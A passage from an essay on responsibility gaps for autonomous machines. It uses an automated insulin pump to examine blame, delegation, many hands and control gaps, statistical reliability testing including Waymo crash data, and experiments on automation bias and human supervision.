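possible hours. Even at a billion checks a second, the engineer would need about 30 million years to go through them all. Engineers can prove some general facts without checking every case, for example that no dose ever exceeds the maximum. But a fixed rule can still surprise the person who wrote it.

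One of Matthias's reasons is that some machines act beyond their maker's "observation horizon", so the maker may hear of a fault too late to intervene. This also applies to the engineer who goes home and never looks at the pump again. But the engineer chose not to look, and it would be strange if people could escape responsibility that way.

Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, in regions with no senior pathologist. Its makers set it to report cancer when in doubt, so it will frighten some healthy patients. Matthias says the programmer is not responsible for these false alarms if people knew the program's limits beforehand, because society has decided that its benefits outweigh its risks. But the makers foresaw the false alarms, so any defence they have rests on the risk being worth taking, not on their ignorance.

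### Foreseeing a kind of failure

Someone who drops bricks from a bridge onto a busy motorway does not know which car the bricks will hit. If a driver dies, that person is still responsible, because they could foresee that somebody might die in this way. So premise 1 is false if it requires people to foresee the particular harm. It is much more plausible if it only requires them to foresee harm of that kind, but then premise 3 is often false, because makers can often foresee the kind of harm their systems might cause.

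Matthias considers something like this reply in a footnote. He accepts that people can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, but argues that such predictions don't help settle who is responsible, because they don't guarantee against errors. His example is that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. This figure is no guarantee, but a manufacturer who sells a thousand such lifts can expect about thirty to do worse and, like the engineer who can forecast the pump's yearly errors, cannot blame their performance on bad luck.

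Still, Matthias has a point, because foresight can be too vague to matter. Every engineer knows that machines sometimes fail. If that were enough to make them blameworthy for every failure, nobody could build anything without being to blame for something. Engineers are blameworthy only if they could foresee enough to do something about the failure. Knowing that some doses will be wrong is not enough to work out what to change. But an engineer who can foresee that the sensor will read too high when the wearer has taken a painkiller can choose another sensor or warn the wearer, even without knowing the wearer's name or the time of the dose.

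Even a designer who foresees harm only vaguely has reason to take some general precautions, such as a maximum dose, an alarm and a telephone number for reporting problems. These help with failures that nobody has thought of. An engineer who left out the maximum dose cannot excuse a huge overdose by saying that its cause was unforeseeable.

### Three seizures

In each of these cases, the sensor reads too high, the pump gives too much insulin, and the wearer has a seizure.

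- **The painkiller.** A common painkiller disturbs the sensor. The sensor's data sheet warns about this, but the engineer never reads it.
- **The interference.** Electrical interference disturbs the sensor very occasionally. The engineer knows this, adds a filter, limits the dose and tells doctors about the remaining risk, which nobody knows how to reduce further.
- **The new medicine.** The engineer tests the sensor with every medicine that wearers are likely to take. Three years later, a new medicine comes onto the market and disturbs the sensor through a chemical reaction that no chemist knew about.

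| Case | Is the engineer to blame? | What is there to explain? | What repair is due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | Yes | Why nobody read the warning | An apology, compensation and a safer pump |
| Interference | Not if the risk was worth taking | Why the firm sold the pump despite the risk | Arguably compensation, and a better filter if one appears |
| New medicine | Not for the first seizure | What happened, and what the engineer had tested | Arguably compensation, and an immediate warning to doctors |

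The engineer in the painkiller case was negligent, meaning they failed to take the care a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. Like John, who threw away the treadmill's instructions without reading them, the engineer cannot use ignorance as an excuse.

In the interference case, the engineer knew that some risk remained after reasonable precautions. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) compare a drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes. Everyone who drives puts other people at some risk, but only the drunk driver makes that risk unacceptably high. The engineer can similarly argue that the pump's risk was acceptable, for instance because wearers would have had more seizures without it.

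Sparrow would add that the engineer disclosed the risk. He thinks that if manufacturers make a weapon's limits clear, responsibility for the resulting mistakes passes to those who send it into battle anyway. This argument is strongest when the people warned can act on the warning. A wearer who knows about the painkiller can take a different one, but one who knows about the interference can only accept the risk or give up the pump. A warning also doesn't excuse a fault that the engineer could easily have fixed. For example, a car maker has to fix brakes that may fail on hills, even if the manual warns drivers about the problem.

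The new medicine gives the engineer a real but temporary excuse. After several wearers on the medicine have had seizures, somebody ought to notice. If the engineer never looks at the pumps again and has not arranged for anyone else to, the seizures may go on for years, and by the twentieth seizure the case is much more like the painkiller case. To prevent this, reports of seizures only have to reach someone who can warn doctors or change the pump. Nobody has to watch each dose. So a designer who doesn't supervise can be blameless for a failure that nobody could have known about, but not for leaving everyone unable to learn from it.

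People can be compensated for harm even when nobody is to blame. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss, as it often does through taxes and insurance. A firm could likewise add a little to the price of each pump and use the money to compensate anyone the pumps harm. Courts have their own rules about who must pay.

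### Responsibility through delegation

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, tries to show that people can be responsible for a harm even if they lacked control and knowledge when it happened. In one of her examples, care home robots help elderly residents to stand up, adapting to each resident's preferences. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard, for reasons no one can discern, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

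Porter builds on the idea of delegation that Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio applied to office lights. The care home's manager delegated a task to the robot. The robot's designers and the people who approved it also took part in that decision, because they made it fit for such tasks and set its limits. Porter holds that Tom's injury is attributable to all of them, meaning that it is theirs in the sense that moral judgment requires. This does not by itself make them blameworthy, but they are to blame if they were negligent or if the purpose of using the robot did not justify the risk.

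The condition about purpose is a useful addition. Suppose the engineer's pump delivered a tanning drug instead of insulin, with the same rate of dangerous errors. The engineer might have tested it just as carefully and disclosed the same risk, but few people would think a suntan worth a chance of a seizure.

The claim that responsibility passes back through delegation without control or knowledge is harder to accept. Porter treats delegation as an exception to the usual conditions, and a defender of the responsibility-gap argument will ask why it should be one. The best answer is probably that responsibility can be traced to the choice to hand over the task, when the manager and the designers had control and knowledge. But this makes them responsible for taking a risk. Attributing Tom's particular injury to them requires a further argument if nobody could have known that a lawnmower would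 matter.

Delegation also describes the manager better than the engineer. The manager had a job to do and gave it to a robot, but the engineer never had the job of dosing each wearer. The engineer built a device that doctors and wearers could give that job to. Porter replies that designing and approving a machine for a task is part of a larger decision to delegate that task. This is reasonable when designers know what the task will be, but less so if a hospital uses the machine for something they never intended.

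### Many hands

A real pump has many makers, each of whom may have done too little wrong to deserve much blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the problem is older than learning machines, since bureaucracies and companies have it too. An automated car makes it worse because the car maker may use software from a second company, machine learning from a third and data from thousands of other drivers, while separate agencies set standards, manage traffic and license the driver.

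*Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, shows that a similar problem can arise in a group of only three people. In its example, a committee votes separately on three conditions for a pay cut, and the cut goes ahead although every member opposes it. The same could happen at the pump firm if it released the pump whenever a majority of three engineers approved each part.

| | Sensor is safe | Dosing rule is safe | Alarm works | Would release the pump? |
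|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Engineer C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The firm releases it |

All three engineers think the pump is unsafe, and the firm releases it anyway. If the pump harms someone, each engineer can truthfully say they thought it should not go on sale.

They may still be at fault for using this voting procedure, or for saying nothing when they saw the result. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a related case in which a factory machine injures a worker because safety officers failed to put protective measures in place. The machine operators have an excuse, but the safety officers do not. When everyone close to a harm seems blameless, the people who arranged their work may be at fault.

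Miller (2025) argues that responsibility for autonomous weapons can be collective, or shared by several people. Leaders who deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, is unpredictable are responsible for the unjust harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller also wants institutions to define people's roles so that those who control weapons can use their moral judgement properly.

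This explains how an engineer can be responsible without being solely responsible, or even in control. Miller lists using feedback to monitor and correct a machine among the features of a controlling agent, and the absent engineer does not do this. However, appealing to what people knew or should have known covers the painkiller and the interference but not the first seizure caused by the new medicine. It also leaves open how large each person's share of the responsibility is. If a firm tells a hundred employees that they are all responsible, perhaps none of them will feel responsible enough to act. Assigning one named person to read seizure reports would probably help more.

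### Taking responsibility at will

Champagne and Tonkens (2015) suggest that when nobody would otherwise be responsible, a senior officer could write a "blank check", accepting blame in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. But blame seems to require a fault, and a careful officer does not become at fault by volunteering, just as an innocent person does not become guilty by confessing. A careless officer would be to blame even without volunteering.

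A more modest idea is that people can take on a duty to answer for a harm, much as they do by making a promise. After the first seizure caused by the new medicine, the engineer could tell the wearer's family, "I will find out what happened, and you can hold me to that." A particular person would then owe the family an explanation, which many families would value more than a letter from an insurer. The engineer can do this because they helped make the pump. The same offer from a stranger would seem odd, or even insulting.

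Such an engineer might not volunteer. The firm could make the duty a condition of the job, so that the engineer accepts it before any harm occurs. That would more reliably ensure that someone has to explain the harm, but the family would still have nobody to blame. And if Baum and colleagues are right that designers have to answer anyway, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions, volunteering mainly settles which of them answers.

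### Whether a gap is a problem

Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks why we should worry about responsibility gaps, even if they exist. Simpson and Müller (2016) argued that some are acceptable. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe their argument, we accept that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, provided everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would likewise accept autonomous machines if the machines reduced the total risk and kept the risk to each person small, and if their makers made failures as rare as is technologically feasible.

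Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some responsibility gaps are acceptable, but doubt that this tells us which ones. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry that experts will set their own standard. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying only on what other doctors consider acceptable.

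The comparison with bridges suits a fixed pump better than a machine that keeps learning, because engineers can test the same dosing rule that wearers will use. The worry about experts applies to both. An engineer may think that one seizure in a certain number of years is a good record, but wearers should have a say in what counts as good.

### Four gaps, and what design can do about them

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who discuss the responsibility gap treat at least four different problems as one, and that all of them can arise with machines that do not learn.

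- In a **culpability gap**, nobody deserves blame for a harm, although it may look like the kind of harm for which somebody should.
- In a **moral accountability gap**, people cannot explain their own decisions to each other. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
- In a **public accountability gap**, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. In some US states, private contractors could not or would not explain errors in the systems that handled welfare benefits.
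- In an **active responsibility gap**, people do not know that they have a duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it. An example is a manager who sincerely believes that reducing a product's harmful effects is someone else's job.

Design can help most with moral accountability. If the pump uses a rule that people can read, and records each reading and dose, the doctor can find out why a wearer got too much insulin at 3:05. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that this transparency isn't enough, because a person may understand a system only after the harm or have no power to change it.

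Public accountability depends on the same records and on who may see them. A public health service that buys the pump needs a contractual right to inspect the dosing rule and staff who can understand it. An engineer who makes the pump easy to inspect still can't force the firm to allow inspection.

Engineers must have active responsibility before they can produce a good design. The engineer who ignored the data sheet lacked it, and no feature of the pump could have supplied it. A firm can help by training engineers, telling them clearly what they must check and giving them time to check it.

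Culpability is different because better design can make the gap larger. Suppose the firm's pumps give 100 badly wrong doses a year, 90 of them because of carelessness. If the engineers remove all the careless causes, ten bad doses remain, and nobody is to blame for them. The proportion of bad doses with nobody to blame rises from 10% to 100%, although wearers are much safer. This supports the view that some culpability gaps are acceptable, since nobody would put the careless faults back in order to have someone to blame.

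The survey *Responsibility Gaps* objects that treating all four as versions of one problem is confusing, since they have different causes and may need different solutions. The pump example seems to support this, because clear records would help a great deal with explanations but would not make anyone culpable if no one already was.

### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think responsibility gaps do not exist. They define a responsibility gap as a case where a machine or organisation did something for which blame is fitting, although no human can be blamed. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and they hold that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So the definition is contradictory.

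Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people believe in these responsibility gaps. They say people forget that some harms are nobody's fault, or that someone may be to blame indirectly, as a person who sabotages a car is to blame for the crash. People may also compare the machine to an adult soldier, who would deserve blame for the same act. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say a young child is a better comparison, since we do not blame young children either.

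Whether the argument succeeds depends on how a responsibility gap is defined. *Responsibility Gaps* defines it as a mismatch between how much responsibility people strongly feel someone should bear and how much the leading theories allow us to assign. Such a mismatch is not contradictory, because strong feelings can be mistaken. For example, the family of the wearer on the new medicine may feel that somebody must be to blame when nobody is.

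Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would rather talk about control gaps. A machine has a control gap if the control it actually has falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is roughly what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control. The pump has none, but its designers can make it behave as if it did. In practice, they judge this by risk. If *r* is the risk that a machine poses to people and *a* is the highest acceptable risk for a machine of its kind, it has a control gap when

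*r* > *a*.

The people who design, make and regulate machines have a duty to close such gaps. They can do so by improving the machine's control or by giving its operator a real ability to correct it. They can also lower the risk by restricting where people may use the machine or through safety engineering. Safety engineers distinguish barriers that prevent a dangerous event from barriers that limit the damage afterwards. On the pump, a maximum dose would be a preventive barrier, while an alarm that wakes the wearer when their blood sugar falls would limit the damage.

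An engineer can therefore close a control gap by finding the fault in time and adding a barrier that makes the risk acceptable. A later seizure may then be nobody's fault. An engineer who knows about the gap and leaves it open is to blame even before anyone is hurt. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that this engineer would also be indirectly to blame for a seizure that resulted from the gap.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go too far, however, when they say that a machine's control gap is always due to a failure by the people behind it. The pump was far too dangerous for anyone taking the new medicine, but no one had neglected a duty. They could reply that we should judge risk by the evidence available at the time. The pump would then have had no control gap until someone discovered the reaction, although it was just as dangerous before. It seems better to say that the gap was there all along, and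 that the duty to close it began when somebody could have known about it.

Their theory also shifts the question from the engineer's control to the pump's. A control gap concerns how well the pump controls its own behaviour, and an engineer can close it through good design without supervising each dose. But this doesn't show that the engineer controls the pump, just as a well-trained guide dog's safe behaviour when its trainer is far away doesn't show that the trainer controls the dog.

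In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp has since proposed replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones: epistemic responsibility gaps, where it is hard to identify who is to blame, and control misalignments, where the wrong people or systems have control. If a sensor maker and a software firm blame each other for a seizure, and neither kept records, the wearer faces an epistemic gap that better records could close. The firm whose engineer has left, leaving the pumps to a manager who never studied the dosing rule, has a control misalignment, which records alone won't fix.

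## Statistical evidence: what testing can show about reliability

An engineer who won't monitor the pump's doses has to know whether it is reliable before it is used, rather than finding out along the way, and much of that knowledge has to come from tests. A dangerous pump can get through a short test without a mistake, so the engineer has to work out how much a run of good results shows about its reliability.

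### What a clean test shows

Let *p* be the chance that any one decision by the pump leads to a harmful dose. Suppose the decisions are independent, meaning that a harmful dose from one does not change the chance of a harmful dose from another. The chance that one decision avoids a harmful dose is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* decisions in a row all avoid one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the pump gets all *n* right, the engineer can ask how bad it could be and still have had a reasonable chance of doing so. Statisticians commonly rule out any *p* that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest *p* they cannot rule out is the one for which

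(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* decisions without a harmful error, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. This means that if the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, fewer than one such test in twenty would finish without a harmful error. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the pump is that safe, because that chance also depends on what the engineer had reason to believe before the test.

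Drug researchers call this the rule of three. They use it when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect, because the drug may still cause it, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

### The pump's numbers

The pump makes 288 decisions a day, so 100,000 wearers produce 28.8 million. At one harmful error in ten million decisions, that is about 2.9 harmful errors a day, or 1,050 a year. To show that the rate is no higher than this, the engineer needs

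*n* = 3 ÷ (1/10,000,000) = 30 million

decisions without a harmful error. A trial with 300 volunteers would produce slightly more than that in a year.

This is feasible, but the pump has to be much more reliable than the claim requires. A pump that averages one harmful error per ten million decisions has only a 5% chance of getting through 30 million without one. For a 90% chance, its error rate would have to be about 28 times lower. The engineer could instead run a longer trial that allows a few errors.

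The assumption of independence is more worrying, because a sensor that reads too high may do so for days and cause many wrong doses. Suppose each sensor lasts ten days and is either good or bad throughout. The 300 volunteers have then tested about 11,000 sensors, and a clean result shows only that fewer than about one in 3,650 is bad. Since 100,000 wearers would start 10,000 sensors a day, nearly three bad ones could come into use every day.

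Some machines must be so reliable that no feasible test is long enough to confirm that they are. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft computers that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one computer, and 114 years with 10,000 of them.

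Once the pump is on sale, the pumps in use make 30 million decisions in about 25 hours. But these decisions are evidence only if somebody finds out which doses were harmful, so an engineer who never looks at the pumps learns nothing from them, even after a billion doses.

### From 275 million miles to real fleets

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to automated cars. They treated each mile as a trial and wrote *R* for the chance of driving a mile without a failure and *C* for the level of confidence:

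*C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ

With *C* = 0.95 and *R* = 1 − *p*, this is the pump's equation again. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that automated cars do no worse takes

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

That was the easiest case because it assumed that the cars cause no deaths. If they do cause some, but are 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish, before companies put automated cars on sale, how many deaths and injuries the cars would cause. Google's test fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles at the time.

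That project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
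| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row shows that the cars had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo could show this with fewer than 11 billion miles because the difference is much larger than 20% and serious injuries are more common than deaths. The company says it still has too few miles to show a difference in deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance.

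The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on similar roads in those areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The cars can't be compared with only sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Insurance claims offer a partial check by allowing a comparison with newer cars, which have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims than for the latest generation of human-driven vehicles.

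Researchers outside the company also found fewer crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the American road-safety institute IIHS, reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally tell the police about, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the cars had 4% more crashes. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

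Driverless crashes could look milder than they are because empty taxis have no passengers to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes involved a car without passengers. Among crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of crashes with human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when only occupied cars were counted, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. These figures measure the severity of crashes, not their frequency. Waymo points out that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, have fallen by a similar amount.

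The data exclude freeways, come from cities with little snow, and combine many versions of the software. Within those limits, they are strong evidence that a machine can drive more safely than people without anyone approving each maneuver. They are weaker evidence that it could do so if its designers stopped monitoring it, because Waymo keeps studying and updating its cars, and a car can signal a remote worker for help in an unclear situation.

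Testing can show that a system is unreliable much more quickly than it can show that one is reliable. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track. The system crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times the average human rate. At that rate, a thousand miles of testing gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. The tests also revealed dangerous situations that nobody had known about.

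### Use that differs from the test

A test result applies only to conditions like those of the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used, so the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

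Suppose the pump makes 0.5 harmful errors per ten million decisions when the wearer is at rest, and 100 per ten million during hard exercise. The trial volunteers exercise hard for 0.5% of the time, but the members of a football team do so for 10%. Their error rates per ten million decisions are then:

- Volunteers: 0.995 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 100 ≈ 1
- Football team: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 100 ≈ 10.5

The pump is ten times as dangerous for the team, although nobody has changed it. The classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves had the same weakness. If the engineer knew both rates, anyone could calculate the risk for a new group of wearers, but a trial that only counted errors would give the single figure of one in ten million.

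A trial gives weaker evidence about small groups. The engineer can also apply the rule of three to part of the trial, such as the three volunteers out of 300 who are over eighty. They account for about 315,000 decisions in a year. If none is harmful, the engineer can say only that the error rate for people over eighty is below about one in 105,000, which is nearly a hundred times weaker than the claim for the whole trial.

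Simulation makes it easier to test more conditions. A computer that worked through a thousand decisions a second would finish 30 million in under nine hours. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether we can trust the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are correct. If the simulated wearers never roll over onto their sensors, the test won't reveal the bad dose the pump would give when they do.

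### One fault in every copy

When one pump's motor wears out, the other pumps usually keep working. Software does not wear out, and Butler and Finelli explain that its faults are there from the start and that its failures look random only because the inputs vary. Every pump running the same software has the same faults, and will make the same mistake if it gets the same input.

Suppose a programming slip makes every pump give one dangerous dose on 29 February. A year-long trial that does not include that date produces 31.5 million good decisions, and the formula puts the error rate below one in ten million. On the next 29 February, 100,000 wearers get a dangerous dose. The formula failed because the decisions were not independent. Every pump had the same fault tied to the same date, so for this fault the engineer had tested only one calendar year, however many volunteers took part.

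An average also doesn't show whether errors are spread out or happen together. An average of 2.9 harmful errors a day over four years is about 4,200 errors, and the average would be the same if they all happened in one night. A country's hospitals could probably treat 2.9 extra patients a day, but not 4,200 in one night. Devitt (2020), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, expects people to demand much more competence from an autonomous weapon than from a human soldier in the same conditions, because a soldier's error affects one unit, while the weapon's may recur in hundreds or thousands of copies.

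Engineers sometimes try to solve this by having two teams write separate programs that check each other. If each program fails once in 10,000 decisions, and they fail independently, they fail together once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli argue, however, that nobody can assume independence, since both teams may find the same part of the problem difficult. If just 1% of one program's failures coincide with failures of the other, they fail together once in a million decisions, a hundred times as often.

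### Systems that change after testing

After the trial, the firm finds and corrects a minor fault, but the 30 million good decisions came from the old software. The new version is probably better, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how serious the new fault might be. They see no way to gain high confidence in the new version except to run it for a long time without a failure resulting from the change.

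Correcting faults also improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one military command system, the average time to the next failure was about 289 units after testers had found 40 failures, and 1,054 after 130. Total testing time rose from 6,380 units to 74,364 over the same period. Testing had increased nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure had increased less than fourfold. This is probably because testers first find the faults that cause failures most often, and the rest take much longer to appear.

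A firm that updates the pump every month would need 30 million new decisions each month to support the same claim by testing alone. With 100,000 wearers, it would get them in about a day, but the wearers would bear the risk. The firm could give the update to a few hundred people first and check that the new version behaves like the old one on recorded glucose readings. Even this is difficult if the pump keeps learning separately for each wearer, because there are soon 100,000 different dosing rules, each with only a short record.

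### Reliable overall, unpredictable tonight

Suppose the engineer has dealt with all of this and knows that the error rate is exactly one in ten million and that errors are independent. Among 100,000 wearers, the firm should expect about 1,050 harmful errors a year, and the total will fall between roughly 990 and 1,115 in 95% of years. Each wearer has about a 1% chance of a harmful error per year. The firm can forecast its yearly total to within about 6%, but it cannot predict whether a particular wearer will have a harmful error on a given night.

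A casino owner is in a similar position. The owner can forecast fairly well what the roulette tables will earn this year, and can raise those earnings by changing the rules or adding a table, but does not control where the ball lands on the next spin unless the wheel is rigged. If control required only reliability, the engineer would control the pump's yearly record, as the owner controls the takings, but not any individual dose.

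Requiring the engineer to predict each dose would be too strict, however. Even a nurse sitting beside the wearer at 3:05 may not know what the pump is about to do. The nurse has control because they can stop a bad dose when they see it. The engineer cannot, so control by design needs a substitute for this ability to intervene.

Knowing what the pump would do under given conditions is the best candidate for what separates the engineer from the owner of a roulette wheel. The engineer may not know tonight's readings, but can know what dose would follow from any particular set of them, which conditions make the sensor unreliable, and how large the worst possible dose is. The wheel's owner has no such knowledge about single spins. Any control over single doses therefore requires this knowledge as well as the reliability needed to control the pump's overall record. Counting errors in a trial measures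 only reliability. To learn what the pump would do under given conditions, the engineer has to study the dosing rule and find out why each error happened.

### Who has to know

According to Devitt, meaningful human control requires a weapon's operators to know that it is reliable and suitable for the context. She compares an expert archer, who senses the wind and waits for a lull, with a novice who shoots rashly. The novice may want to hit the bullseye just as much, but does not have full control of the shot.

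Two engineers could release identical, excellent pumps even though only one of them ran the trial. The engineer who skipped it was lucky that the pump was reliable. If control by design is to support responsibility, the designer needs good evidence that the pump is reliable, as well as a reliable pump. This requirement conflicts with the view that control depends only on how the machine behaves, which implies that both engineers have the same control.

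The engineer's trial results cover only half of what Devitt asks for. Reliability depends on the environment, and only the doctor knows that this patient plays football every day. Neither of them alone knows whether the pump is reliable for this patient, so the doctor has to combine the trial results with what they know about the patient when prescribing it.

The doctor does not have to repeat the trial or understand the software. Devitt discusses reliabilism, a theory of knowledge on which a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the person who holds it cannot explain the process. People trust thermometers in this way. She argues that they can likewise test and trust an AI system without knowing how it reaches each decision. But someone must have checked the thermometer, and only the firm is well placed to check the pump before it goes on sale.

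The doctor therefore depends on what the firm discloses. The figure of one harmful error in ten million is true of the volunteers but badly misleading for the footballer. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability must be explicit. For the pump, that means stating who took part in the trial, how the error rate changes with exercise, and which groups were too small to support a conclusion. If the firm leaves this out, the doctor cannot know that the pump suits the patient, and the firm bears more of the responsibility for a bad match.

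The doctor's half of this knowledge can go out of date when the patient takes up a new sport, and the firm's half can when the firm changes the software. An engineer who leaves nobody to track such changes knows only that the pump was reliable for people like the volunteers when it was released.

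## Experiments on people who monitor machines and people who assign blame

The firm could try to make up for what it doesn't know by having a person check every dose. People who defend control by supervision assume this would add control. Psychologists have been testing similar assumptions since the 1940s.

### Long watches and wrong advice

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. They had to press a key whenever the pointer moved twice the usual distance, which happened about two dozen times an hour. They missed about 15% of these double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

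A good machine goes wrong far less often than Mackworth's pointer. If one dose in ten million is badly wrong, a nurse who checked all of one wearer's doses would wait about 95 years on average to see a bad one. A nurse who caught every bad dose but mistakenly cancelled one good dose in a thousand would cancel about 10,000 good doses for every bad one. That might still be worthwhile, because skipping five minutes of insulin usually does much less harm than an overdose. But a supervisor has to be extremely accurate to improve on a very reliable machine.

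People also tend to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not point it out, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch instruments in a simulated cockpit and gave some of the students an automated aid that usually told them when to respond. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although it contradicted other instruments that they knew were always right.

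One possible reason is that people who share a task feel less responsible for it and unconsciously leave part of it to their co-workers. According to *Check the box!*, which discusses AI systems that help choose job applicants, this also happens when the co-worker is a machine. Designers could do this too. An engineer who expects a nurse to check each dose may test the pump less thoroughly, while the nurse relies on the engineer's tests.

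### When a supervisor helps and when one does harm

People can also trust a machine too little. In the first experiment in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so students could not always tell which items were defective. A machine classified each item by showing a red or green light. The student then accepted or rejected the item and immediately learned whether that was correct. The student made the final decision on every item, as control by supervision requires.

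The researchers varied the overlap so that some students were "weak", able to classify about 69% of items correctly by themselves, and others were "strong", at about 87%. One machine was about 69% accurate and the other about 87%. Each student practised on 50 items with each machine and then classified 50 more. The last column converts the sensitivity scores that Douer and Meyer report into percentages, so it is approximate.

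| Student | Machine | Correct if the machine decides alone | Correct if the student decides with the machine's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 71% |
| Weak | Strong | 87% | 84% |
| Strong | Weak | 69% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 87% | 90% |

In three of the four pairings, the machine supervised by a student did better than the machine alone. Supervision helped even when both were strong, because they judged from separate information and tended to make different mistakes. It made the results worse when the machine was much better than the student. This case matters most for control by design, because its defenders have in mind machines that are more reliable than the people who might monitor them.

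In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) repeated the task with 30 weak students while 30 others watched. They report how often the students rejected good and bad items after each light, so we can calculate how many mistakes were made and corrected. Out of 1,000 items, the strong machine alone would misjudge about 130. The students corrected about 45 of these mistakes and accepted the other 85, but they also overruled the machine about 104 times when it was right. Mistakes therefore rose from 130 to about 189, and accuracy fell from 87% to 81%.

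The same students therefore followed bad advice and rejected good advice. They would have done better by simply obeying the light, but then nobody would have been supervising the machine.

The participants were students judging rectangles, whereas a nurse has more training and more at stake. A nurse may also have better information. In an earlier paper, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) argue that people contribute significantly only if they add something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information. A wearer who is about to play football has information that the pump lacks, but can enter it into the pump without approving 288 doses a day.

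### Measuring the human share

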